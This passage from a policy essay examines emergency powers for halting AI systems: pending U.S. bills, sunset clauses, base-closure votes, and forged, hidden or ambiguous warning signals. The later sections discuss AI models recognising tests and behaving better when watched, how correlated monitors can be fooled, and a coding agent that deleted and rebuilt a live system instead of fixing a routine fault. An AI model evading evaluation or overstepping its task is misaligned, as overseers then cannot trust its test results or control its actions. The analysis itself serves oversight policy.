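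Critics doubted that a special regime would make people safer. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge argued the same year that a separate legal system for emergencies would make it easier to set ordinary rights aside. Ackerman's system also assumes that the legislature can recognise a real emergency after half a year. An adversary who can wait that long needs to win over only 21 of 100 members to block renewal of the emergency powers. If an AI company's system had to stay off for a year, the rising majorities required for renewal would make the halt easiest to end just when people had begun to forget why it was necessary.

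South Africa has a milder version in its constitution. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, and each later extension needs 60%. But strict controls on one power are of little use if a government can do much the same thing under another. When COVID-19 arrived, the government used a disaster law instead of declaring a state of emergency, which let a minister extend the powers month by month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted two years and included a ban on selling alcohol and tobacco.

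### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of siding with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and troops went to the parliament building.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, and he cannot veto that demand. After President Yoon declared martial law, members climbed fences to get into the building while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. About two and a half hours after the announcement, the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had declared it.

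The Assembly impeached Yoon on its second attempt, on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. A Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026.

Other controls failed that night. Yoon had to consult his cabinet first, but the meeting lasted only a few minutes, and he went ahead although most of the ministers who spoke opposed the plan. The constitution reserves martial law for war or a comparable emergency, and there was none. The National Assembly stopped him with a vote that needed only 151 members and that he could not veto. An American president could have taken ten days to decide whether to veto it.

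The result also depended on luck and on other people's behaviour. The opposition and its allies held 192 seats, so they needed no help from Yoon's party. The Constitutional Court partly credited the citizens who gathered outside and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Commanders testified that Yoon had told them to drag members out of the chamber, which he denied. If the troops had moved faster, members could not have used their right to vote. The Assembly has since changed the law so that soldiers and police need the speaker's permission to enter the building.

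### Emergency powers in many countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared constitutions around the world and find emergency rules in about nine out of ten. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that the more extra power a constitution gives the government in an emergency, the more people die in a natural disaster of a given severity. The harm was greater where emergencies are easier to declare. The results surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

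A paper on terrorism found that governments generally became more repressive after declaring an emergency. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was about 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency.

This evidence doesn't prove that the powers cause the harm. Countries whose constitutions favour a strong executive may also have weaker local government and worse hospitals, and a crisis can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. The disaster study may also not apply well to AI, since responding to a flood requires thousands of officials to cooperate, while an AI halt mostly requires a few companies to stop. But the evidence counts against the assumption that a government with more power will necessarily respond better.

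### How often sunset clauses end anything

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed in a dispute among the House, the Senate and President Trump. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of bombings in Birmingham. Parliament renewed or replaced the Act until 2000, when it passed a permanent law.

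Temporary powers can also survive by being written into ordinary law, as happened in France. Parliament extended the emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times. The emergency ended in November 2017, but only after parliament had passed a law containing weaker versions of several of its powers, including house searches.

Sunset clauses sometimes work. Britain's main temporary COVID-19 powers expired on schedule in March 2022. Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977, and in several hundred reviews it has abolished about 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 others elsewhere. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, but they suggest that most powers and agencies with an expiry date continue past it.

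How long an emergency power lasts probably depends partly on who bears the burden. People under secret surveillance seldom know about it, so most cannot campaign against it, while a company whose best model is shut off loses money every day and has lobbyists to press for its return. An order to halt an AI system is therefore more likely than a surveillance power to end too early, and less likely to become permanent.

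### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term the bill defines by deaths or damage.

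The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to wait. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The burden would be on the secretary to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

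A final order would need a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons, and it would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. Every order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

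| Control | National Emergencies Act | South Korean martial law | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The president | The president, after consulting the cabinet | The secretary of commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
| Who else can end it | Congress, subject to a veto | A majority of the Assembly | A federal court |
| Expiry | One year, renewable by notice | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding |
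| Courts | Can strike down particular measures | Can try and remove the president | Can review final orders in one court in Washington |
| Reports | To Congress, on the declaration and spending | To the Assembly, without delay | To four committees within three days, and twice a year |

The bill is much stricter about time and reasons than the National Emergencies Act, but it has the same weakness over renewal, because Congress would receive the orders but never vote on them. To end an order against the president's wishes, Congress would have to pass a law over his veto. The bill leaves the job of checking orders to judges, who could set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The written findings would give them something to check. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on claims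 that the law itself is unconstitutional, so a company might lose 45 days to a mistaken order.

Leaving Congress out helps against an adversary who tries to divide decision-makers, since there is no vote to delay and no group of senators to win over. But everything then depends on one official. If each official has a 20% chance of giving way, as in the earlier example, a single secretary is more likely to give way than a majority of five, 20% against 6%. The under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, must be consulted but cannot overrule the secretary.

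As a safeguard against a missed alarm, the largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers from outside the government, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, who would not be required to act.

The bill also tries to prevent the evasion seen in South Africa. No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk outside the bill's procedure. This protects companies from officials who want to bypass it, but it also means that if the secretary refuses to act, nobody else in the executive branch may act on those grounds. The president could dismiss the secretary, but that takes time, and the president may also oppose acting. A legislature worried about failing to act in a real emergency could let either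 of two officials issue a provisional order and require both to agree to a final one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the country's intelligence director, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. Developers would also have to maintain the technical means to slow down or stop their systems, without which they could not carry out such an order.

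According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is a long time if officials rely on the company's report to learn that something is wrong. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty.

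Consultation is a weak control. Yoon's ministers could object but could not stop him, and the same would be true of the two officials here. Broadband Breakfast mentions no expiry date, hearing or vote of Congress for the shutdown orders, though a short news report could easily leave those out. American companies can challenge most final agency orders in court under general law, so judges would probably have some role anyway.

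The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only one unless another law expressly refers to it. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. Companies could easily exploit a dispute over jurisdiction between the two departments during an emergency.

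### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law, and both will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. At the end of November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was calling for a vote before the new year. He will have more influence in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

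The FRONTIER Act has lost some of its bipartisan support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The dispute is mainly about whether the bill should override state laws, but it could also stop the emergency power from passing. The July version would have overridden state laws on several subjects. Trahan's revised outline would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

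Democrats will control both houses from January, but with 56 senators they cannot override a veto without Republican votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### A halt as a way to take power

Some researchers worry more about people using AI to seize power than about AI seizing it on its own. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse, and that AI systems could replace those people. Soldiers' hesitation mattered in Seoul, but automated surveillance and armed drones would not hesitate unless designed to.

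An emergency power over AI could help with such a plan if it let a government stop everybody's systems except its own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count exclusive access to powerful AI among the main dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could apply an order to one developer, to particular users or to particular purposes. This is useful in an emergency, when hospitals may need to keep a system that others must give up. It would also let a secretary shut down a model that the opposition relies on and leave a friendly company's equally dangerous model running. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so the bill would largely not cover the government's own use of AI.

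The power's limits make it a poor tool for a coup. The secretary could stop a model but could not take it over or order the company to use it for the government. Committee members from both parties would see every order within three days. A government trying to seize power would get more from its control of the army, or from laws that let it direct companies' production in the name of national defence. The risk of abuse is greater in a slow contest, where delaying one company by a few months might decide who leads.

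Drafters could reduce that risk without slowing the first response. They could require an order to cover every model that meets the same finding, including those the government uses, unless the secretary explains each exception to Congress. They could also allow the first 45 days without a vote and require a simple majority in both houses for restrictions to continue after the first final order, which *Chadha* permits. Half of one house could then block continuation. An adversary might still manage that, but it would have to win over far more people than the one it needs under the bill as written.

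## Base-closure commissions and other votes without amendment

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Congress would never vote on an emergency order. A middle course is the vote without amendment, which Congress used to close military bases that its members had protected for a decade.

### Why nobody could close a base

For most of American history the Pentagon and the president closed bases largely as they chose, and members of Congress suspected them of rewarding friends and punishing critics. Smith and Preble (2018) write in *Another BRAC Now* that the Pentagon or the president sometimes threatened to close a base to coerce a member. In 1977 Congress required long studies before any large closure, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. According to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), these rules effectively prevented closures until 1988.

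Some of the facilities that survived were hard to justify. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer, writing for the Cato Institute in 1999, gives the example of a dairy farm that the Naval Academy opened in 1911 after bad milk gave its midshipmen typhoid. When the Navy tried to close the farm in 1965, Congress passed a law forbidding it, and did not lift the ban until 1998.

A legislature may keep bases the country does not need even when every district would gain from closing them all. Suppose 60 of its 100 members each have such a base, and closing one saves every district 1 unit but costs its own district 55. If all sixty close, each district with a base gains 5 and each of the others gains 60. But if members can amend the list, 51 of those with bases can exempt their own and close only the other nine. Each of the 51 then gains 9 instead of 5, each of the nine loses 46, and the country gains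 405 instead of 2,700. Any member with a base might end up among the nine, so the safest choice is to protect every base. Conversable Economist's *Update on the Military Base Realignment and Closure Process* (2025) describes members reasoning this way, refusing to close bases elsewhere for fear that their own might be next.

If nobody can amend the list, members can choose only between closing all sixty and closing none.

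### The procedure

Richard Armey, a Republican congressman, proposed handing the choice to a commission in 1987. The process, known as Base Realignment and Closure or BRAC, changed a little between rounds, but from 1991 it worked like this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*:

1. The Pentagon lists the bases it wants to close or shrink. It must follow published criteria, which put military value above savings, and a long-term plan for the size of the armed forces. GAO checks the data.
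2. An independent commission holds public hearings and visits bases. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent. It can add or remove bases if the Pentagon has strayed substantially from the plan or the criteria. In 2005 it took the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, off the list.
3. The president accepts the commission's list whole or sends it back. If he sends nothing to Congress by the deadline, the round ends.
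4. Congress has 45 days to reject the entire list by a joint resolution.
5. If it does not, the Pentagon must begin the closures within two years and finish them within six.

The law fixes the wording of the rejection, so Congress cannot add exceptions. It also guarantees opponents a chance to vote. A committee that has not reported the resolution after 20 days loses control of it, and debate lasts at most two hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures* (2015). But a president who has just approved the list would probably veto its rejection. As with a national emergency, 34 senators could then sustain the veto and the closures would go ahead, whereas an ordinary law to close the same bases would need a majority in each house.

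Opponents forced five floor votes between 1989 and 2005 and lost them all. The closest was in the House in 2005, when they lost by 324 votes to 85. Frank Tejeda, whose San Antonio district was losing an air force base in 1995, admitted that his speech was probably a "primal scream". Mayer thinks such protests helped members show voters that they had fought.

### What the five rounds achieved

The commissions closed 121 major bases, according to *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*, along with hundreds of smaller sites. GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) reports the spending and the Pentagon's estimate of the savings.

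| Round | Major bases closed | Spending to September 2020 ($ billion) | Pentagon's estimate of yearly savings ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 26 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 1993 | 28 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 27 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 2005 | 24 | 35.9 | 4.0 |
| Total | 121 | 64.5 | 12.0 |

The spending total includes $0.4 billion that the Pentagon could not assign to a round. If its savings figures were right, the first four rounds would pay for themselves after less than four years of full savings, and the 2005 round after about nine. GAO considers the savings estimates outdated, and the Pentagon told GAO that it no longer had complete records of how it calculated them. *Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group that favours another round, puts the yearly savings at $13.8 billion after adjusting for inflation and clean-up costs. The closures very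 probably saved money, but the amount is unknown.

By the late 1980s the Cold War was ending, the deficit was large, and most members of Congress already accepted that some bases had to close, though not in their own districts. The commission procedure let this majority act on that view.

When that view weakened, Congress stopped using the procedure. In 1995 the commission listed two large air force bases in California and Texas, and the Clinton White House said it would keep most of the jobs there by giving the work to private contractors. Mayer reports that members objected so strongly to this interference that they refused the Pentagon's request for two more rounds. They allowed one in 2005, but the Pentagon used it to reorganise and rebuild as well as to cut, and its estimated cost rose from $21 billion to $35 billion.

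Congress then rejected the Pentagon's requests for a new round in every budget from 2013 to 2018, and has regularly banned new rounds in its defence laws. The Pentagon had not asked again by May 2025, according to *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025). Members were partly protecting their districts, but they also had reason to object to the Pentagon's evidence. Its 2017 report estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, and GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to rely on.

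### Trade agreements

Congress has used a related method for trade agreements since 1974. Under the "fast-track" procedure, the president negotiates within goals that Congress sets, and both houses then vote on the agreement by a deadline and without amendment. Other governments are reluctant to make their best offer if Congress can rewrite the deal afterwards, and in the 1960s Congress had refused to carry out part of what American negotiators had agreed to.

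Congress has never voted down a trade agreement under the fast-track procedure, but it still has to approve each one. The House passed the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by only 234 votes to 200, a vote that a base-closure list would easily have survived. The president also decides whether to submit an agreement. Barack Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with eleven other countries in 2016 but never sent it to Congress, because he did not have the votes. A ban on amendments prevents members from changing a package, but they can still block it by not acting, unless it takes effect automatically when Congress does not reject it.

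### A penalty that forced no deal

In August 2011 Congress created a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If seven members agreed on a plan, both houses would vote on it without amendment. If no plan passed, automatic cuts of about $1.2 trillion would begin in January 2013, half of them to defence. The cuts were meant to be so unwelcome to both parties that the parties would compromise to avoid them.

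The "super committee" ended without a deal in November 2011. Republicans would not raise taxes by as much as Democrats wanted, and Democrats would not cut benefits without the tax rises. Each side preferred the automatic cuts to the other's terms. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced them. After they began in March 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, flights ran late, and within a week Congress let the agency move money to bring them back. Congress also raised the spending limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019.

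As with base closures, the cuts took effect by default. But hardly anybody wanted them for their own sake, so few members defended them once they hurt. Cuts are also easy to undo in the next budget, while a closed base is expensive to reopen.

### A board with no members

The 2010 health reform created a board of fifteen experts to restrain spending on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. If forecasts showed costs per patient rising faster than a set target, the board would propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed a different plan that saved as much. As designed, this closely resembled the base-closure method.

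Obama never nominated anyone to the board. Opponents said it would ration care, and doctors, hospitals and drug companies, whose payments it could cut, lobbied against it. Costs never grew fast enough to exceed the target, so nobody had seen the board do any good. Congress abolished it in February 2018.

The law had tried to protect the board from repeal. It gave Congress one chance to abolish the board, through a special resolution that members had to introduce in January 2017 and pass by August with three-fifths of each house. Congress missed that deadline, then repealed the board with an ordinary law six months later.

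### Why a legislature cannot tie its successor

Congress can repeal a fast-track law as easily as any other law, and American courts would not stop it. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted as a general principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

One chamber can change the procedure for such votes without repealing the law. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, and the base-closure law, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, recognises the right of either house to change the procedure "at any time". The House altered the timetable for its vote in 1989, and in 2005 it allowed only the majority leader or someone he chose to call up a resolution rejecting the closures. In April 2008 it went further, voting 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline for a vote on a trade agreement with Colombia, which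 was not approved until 2011.

Either house of Congress can exempt itself from the base-closure method's ban on amendments or its deadline. But the rule that closures happen unless Congress rejects them is ordinary law, which neither house can change alone. An agreement that needs a prompt yes vote, like the one with Colombia, is therefore easier to obstruct than a list that takes effect by default.

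A constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law. Germany's has limited government borrowing since 2009, and changing it takes two-thirds of both chambers. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament reached that majority and exempted much defence spending from the limit, a week before the newly elected members took their seats. Opponents in the new parliament could have blocked the change. A treaty also makes it harder to change course, because a country that overrides it with a new domestic law is still in breach of international law.

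### Would a plan for AI emergencies qualify?

Votes without amendment seem to work when most members agree on the aim before they know who will lose, when the losses fall heavily on a minority, when members accept the list as fair, and when the action they want happens by default. The evidence is thin, with one clear success and two failures, but these conditions fit the cases fairly well.

Getting agreement before the losers are known would be harder for AI than it was for military bases. The Pentagon had 495 major domestic bases before the closures, so most members of Congress could hope that theirs would be spared. Only a handful of companies could build an AI system dangerous enough to halt. Suppose five companies would each gain 10 from knowing that somebody will stop any such system, and the company that has to stop would lose 40. If each is equally likely to be that company, its expected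 loss is 8, and all five should agree. A leading company that thinks it has an even chance of being stopped expects to lose 20 and will refuse. Agreement is therefore easiest to reach while the race is close, or before anyone knows who will lead it.

A halt aimed at one company meets the second condition, since other districts could outvote the company's home district, much as they outvoted San Antonio. The halt no longer meets that condition once hospitals and banks everywhere depend on the company's model, because every member then has constituents asking for an exception. Compensation and backup systems could limit that pressure. Communities that lost a base, for example, received grants and sometimes free land.

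The closure process is also too slow for an emergency. The Pentagon's analysis could take up to four years, and the commission's usually took four months. A commission could instead draw up a standing plan before an emergency, covering which systems an official may halt, which uses stay running and who gets compensated. Congress would vote on the whole plan without amendment. Congress could also provide that a halt continues unless both houses reject it by a deadline. That would keep a few wavering members from ending a needed halt, but it shares the weakness of the National Emergencies Act, so it suits a halt of weeks better than one of a year.

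The default matters more for an AI halt than for a budget cut, because a halt is even easier to undo. A company can restart a model in hours, and its customers will ask it to, just as delayed passengers wanted air traffic controllers back.

A base-closure list had to survive in Congress for only 45 days. An emergency plan for AI might go unused for years, with a few rich companies lobbying against it and no results to show voters. The Medicare board was in that position for eight years. Base closures also had a permanent advocate in the Pentagon. An AI plan would need one too, so Congress should at least fill the office that runs it as soon as the law passes and give it routine work, such as inspections and yearly exercises.

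## False, suppressed and ambiguous signals

A base-closure list took effect unless Congress rejected it. An AI halt could work the same way, with a reported event triggering the halt unless Congress rejected it. An adversary could not then prevent the halt by delaying a vote, so it would have to manipulate the evidence. It could forge an event to trigger an unnecessary response, hide a real event to prevent a response, or keep people arguing about whether anything happened.

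### Making an event appear

On the evening of 31 August 1939, German agents posing as Polish insurgents seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border. Their leader, Alfred Naujocks, described the plan in a November 1945 affidavit that American prosecutors presented at Nuremberg a month later (the French history site PHDN has the transcript). He said Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Nazi security police, had told him that the foreign press and German propaganda needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks. Naujocks was to hold the station while a Polish-speaking German broadcast a call to strike down Germans. The agents left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man the Gestapo had arrested the day before.

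According to TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident*, the raid was one of several border incidents that German commandos staged because Hitler expected the Allies to abandon Poland if they believed it had attacked first. Germany invaded the next morning, and Britain and France declared war two days later. They had watched the crisis build for months and had little reason to trust Berlin's account. But the details of the plot became public only at the trial six years later, too late to help anyone apply a treaty clause that depended on who had attacked first. The 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president was more effective, at least for a day, because his staff skipped the usual checks.

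Officials who already expect an event can also misread evidence as showing that it happened, even when nobody has forged anything. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, told his superiors that he doubted many of the reports. James Stockdale, a navy pilot flying overhead, saw no boats. President Johnson still ordered the bombing of North Vietnamese naval bases, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in the region, with only two senators voting against.

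Intercepted radio messages had persuaded the administration that there had been a second attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects such messages, concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that there had been none. The North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. Hanyok found 122 relevant intelligence reports, but the official version rested on fifteen. Analysts had left nearly 90% of the available material out of their summaries, and had merged two unrelated messages into one translation that became the administration's main proof.

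Hanyok thinks the analysts passed on what fitted the navy's claim because they wanted to support it, not because they conspired. NSA's reply, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), called his case that no attack took place even more convincing than earlier ones, but disputed part of his account of how the agency handled the evidence.

### Alarms that nobody intended

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The warning also appeared at two Pentagon command centres, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Radar sites reported no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*,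 and the commanders stood their forces down.

Newspapers blamed the NORAD false alarm on a training tape loaded by mistake. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test and somehow got into the live display. NORAD investigated for four months and could not reproduce the exact failure. Such a simulation would be excellent material for someone trying to fake an attack, because experts made it realistic and it appeared on several government screens at once.

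The next false alarms had a simpler cause. In June 1980 NORAD was checking its lines by constantly sending the message it would use in a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than fifty cents changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

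*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater 1980), gives three reasons why the command posts soon decided that the data were false: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. A competent forger would have sent every post the same plausible numbers.

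During one of the American alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts them in June 1980.

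On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false reports.

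Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. That probably overstates his role, because several higher headquarters would have examined the alarm, and Soviet plans then called for waiting until warheads had exploded. His judgement was still good, but the false alarm was a random error. A forger who knew his reasoning would have simulated several hundred missiles.

The senators concluded that the 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. But the GAO, Congress's auditor, said in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a government can alarm its rival without coming close to firing.

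### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the sensor is good. Suppose a sensor catches 99% of events and gives a false alarm in 1% of months, and a real event happens once a century. Over a century, the sensor will give about twelve false alarms and one real one, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Both sensors then give false alarms together in only one month in 10,000, and when both sound, the event is real about 89% of the time. Requiring both lowers detection to 98%, because either one can miss the event. Requiring any two of three sensors recovers the lost detection.

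| Rule | False alarms, share of months | Real events detected | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 99% | 8% |
| Two sensors, both needed | 0.01% | 98% | 89% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | almost 100% | 74% |
| Two of three, adversary forces one to alarm | 2% | almost 100% | 4% |
| Two of three, adversary silences one | 0.01% | 98% | 89% |

Without interference, the two-of-three rule gives a false alarm about once in 280 years. If an adversary forces one sensor to alarm, a false alarm from either of the others is enough to trigger the rule, so false alarms come about once in four years. The rule's alarms are then less reliable than those of a single sensor that no one has tampered with. Silencing one sensor does much less damage. An adversary who controls two sensors can force an alarm or prevent one.

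The actual record of missile warnings resembles the single sensor's. In 1979, American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America, and none of those threats was an attack.

### When sensors share a fault

All these figures assume that the sensors err independently. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms instead came from a fault that affects all the sensors at once, two simultaneous alarms would be genuine only 43% of the time, down from 89%. A third alarm would raise the figure to only about 45%, compared with 99.9% for independent sensors, and further sensors of the same kind would barely improve it.

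In June 1980, displays at several command posts showed false missiles, but the data all came on the same circuit from NORAD. Three screens showing an attack were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed. Officers caught the error because the separate feeds from the satellites and from the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles did not pass through the faulty chip.

Monitors of AI could also mistake overlapping sources for independent ones. Three national testing institutes would count as roughly one sensor if they all ran the same tests, relied on logs from one cloud company, or used the same AI model to read those logs. Anyone who altered the shared logs could fool all three institutes whenever they chose. Searching for signs of trouble with a model closely related to the suspect one would be worse, because it might share that model's blind spots or aims.

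### Hiding an event

Volkswagen hid its cars' pollution with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with this software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

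The regulator's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, says the software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs corresponded closely to the conditions that define the official test. A car on a laboratory's rollers, for instance, hardly needs steering. The regulator had published a fixed procedure, which was fair to manufacturers but also let them know exactly what a test would look like.

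Tests outside the official procedure exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and in 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens polluted far more there than in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests, about seven years after it began selling cars with the software. That month the EPA said it would start screening for such devices.

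AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported the same year that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test.

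Triggers that depend on test results are weaker if models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in one test in ten, unless it recognises the test, in which case it always behaves. If it recognises none, a hundred tests are almost certain to catch it. If it recognises 95% of them, the chance of catching it falls to 39%, and at 99% it is less than 10%. Someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being dangerous should still give it a 38% chance after it passes all hundred tests at the 95% recognition rate, though a failed test would remain strong evidence of danger.

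Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that recognised emissions tests, so investigators could prove what the company had done. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no such code to find. The developer also has a motive not to fix this if a bad result would force it to halt.

Watching models in ordinary use is the equivalent of a road test. Bollinger and colleagues describe the gap between laboratory evaluation and deployment as the central problem for detecting a loss of control. They cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine fault in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. But much of the most revealing evidence, such as records of a model's internal activity, stays with the companies, and outsiders see less as agents move from cloud services to users' own machines.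 A host state can also cut off evidence to outsiders, as Russia did when its nuclear test-ban monitoring stations stopped sending data in 2019.

### Keeping an event in doubt

An adversary who can neither forge nor hide an event may still be able to keep it in dispute until a response no longer matters. The argument over Tonkin lasted for decades even without an adversary prolonging it. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, told the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "unimpeachable", and he still found the overall evidence convincing when he wrote his memoirs. The NSA officially maintained that the attack had happened. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, the agency released it only in late 2005, after a researcher had requested it and told *The New York Times* that officials were resisting. The decrypted Vietnamese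 text behind the crucial translation has disappeared, so some questions may never be answered.

Too many alarms can also create doubt. If an adversary doubles each sensor's false alarm rate from 1% of months to 2%, two alarms together are genuine only 67% of the time. If it raises the rate to 5%, they are genuine only 25% of the time. Officials who know this will reasonably hesitate, and a real emergency can begin during the delay.

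In 1980 Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the false data, and asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a more gradual danger, complacency about false alerts. Six days before the June alarms, displays at two command centres had briefly shown 2,020 and 9,000 incoming missiles, and nobody called a conference.

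### Defences and what they cost

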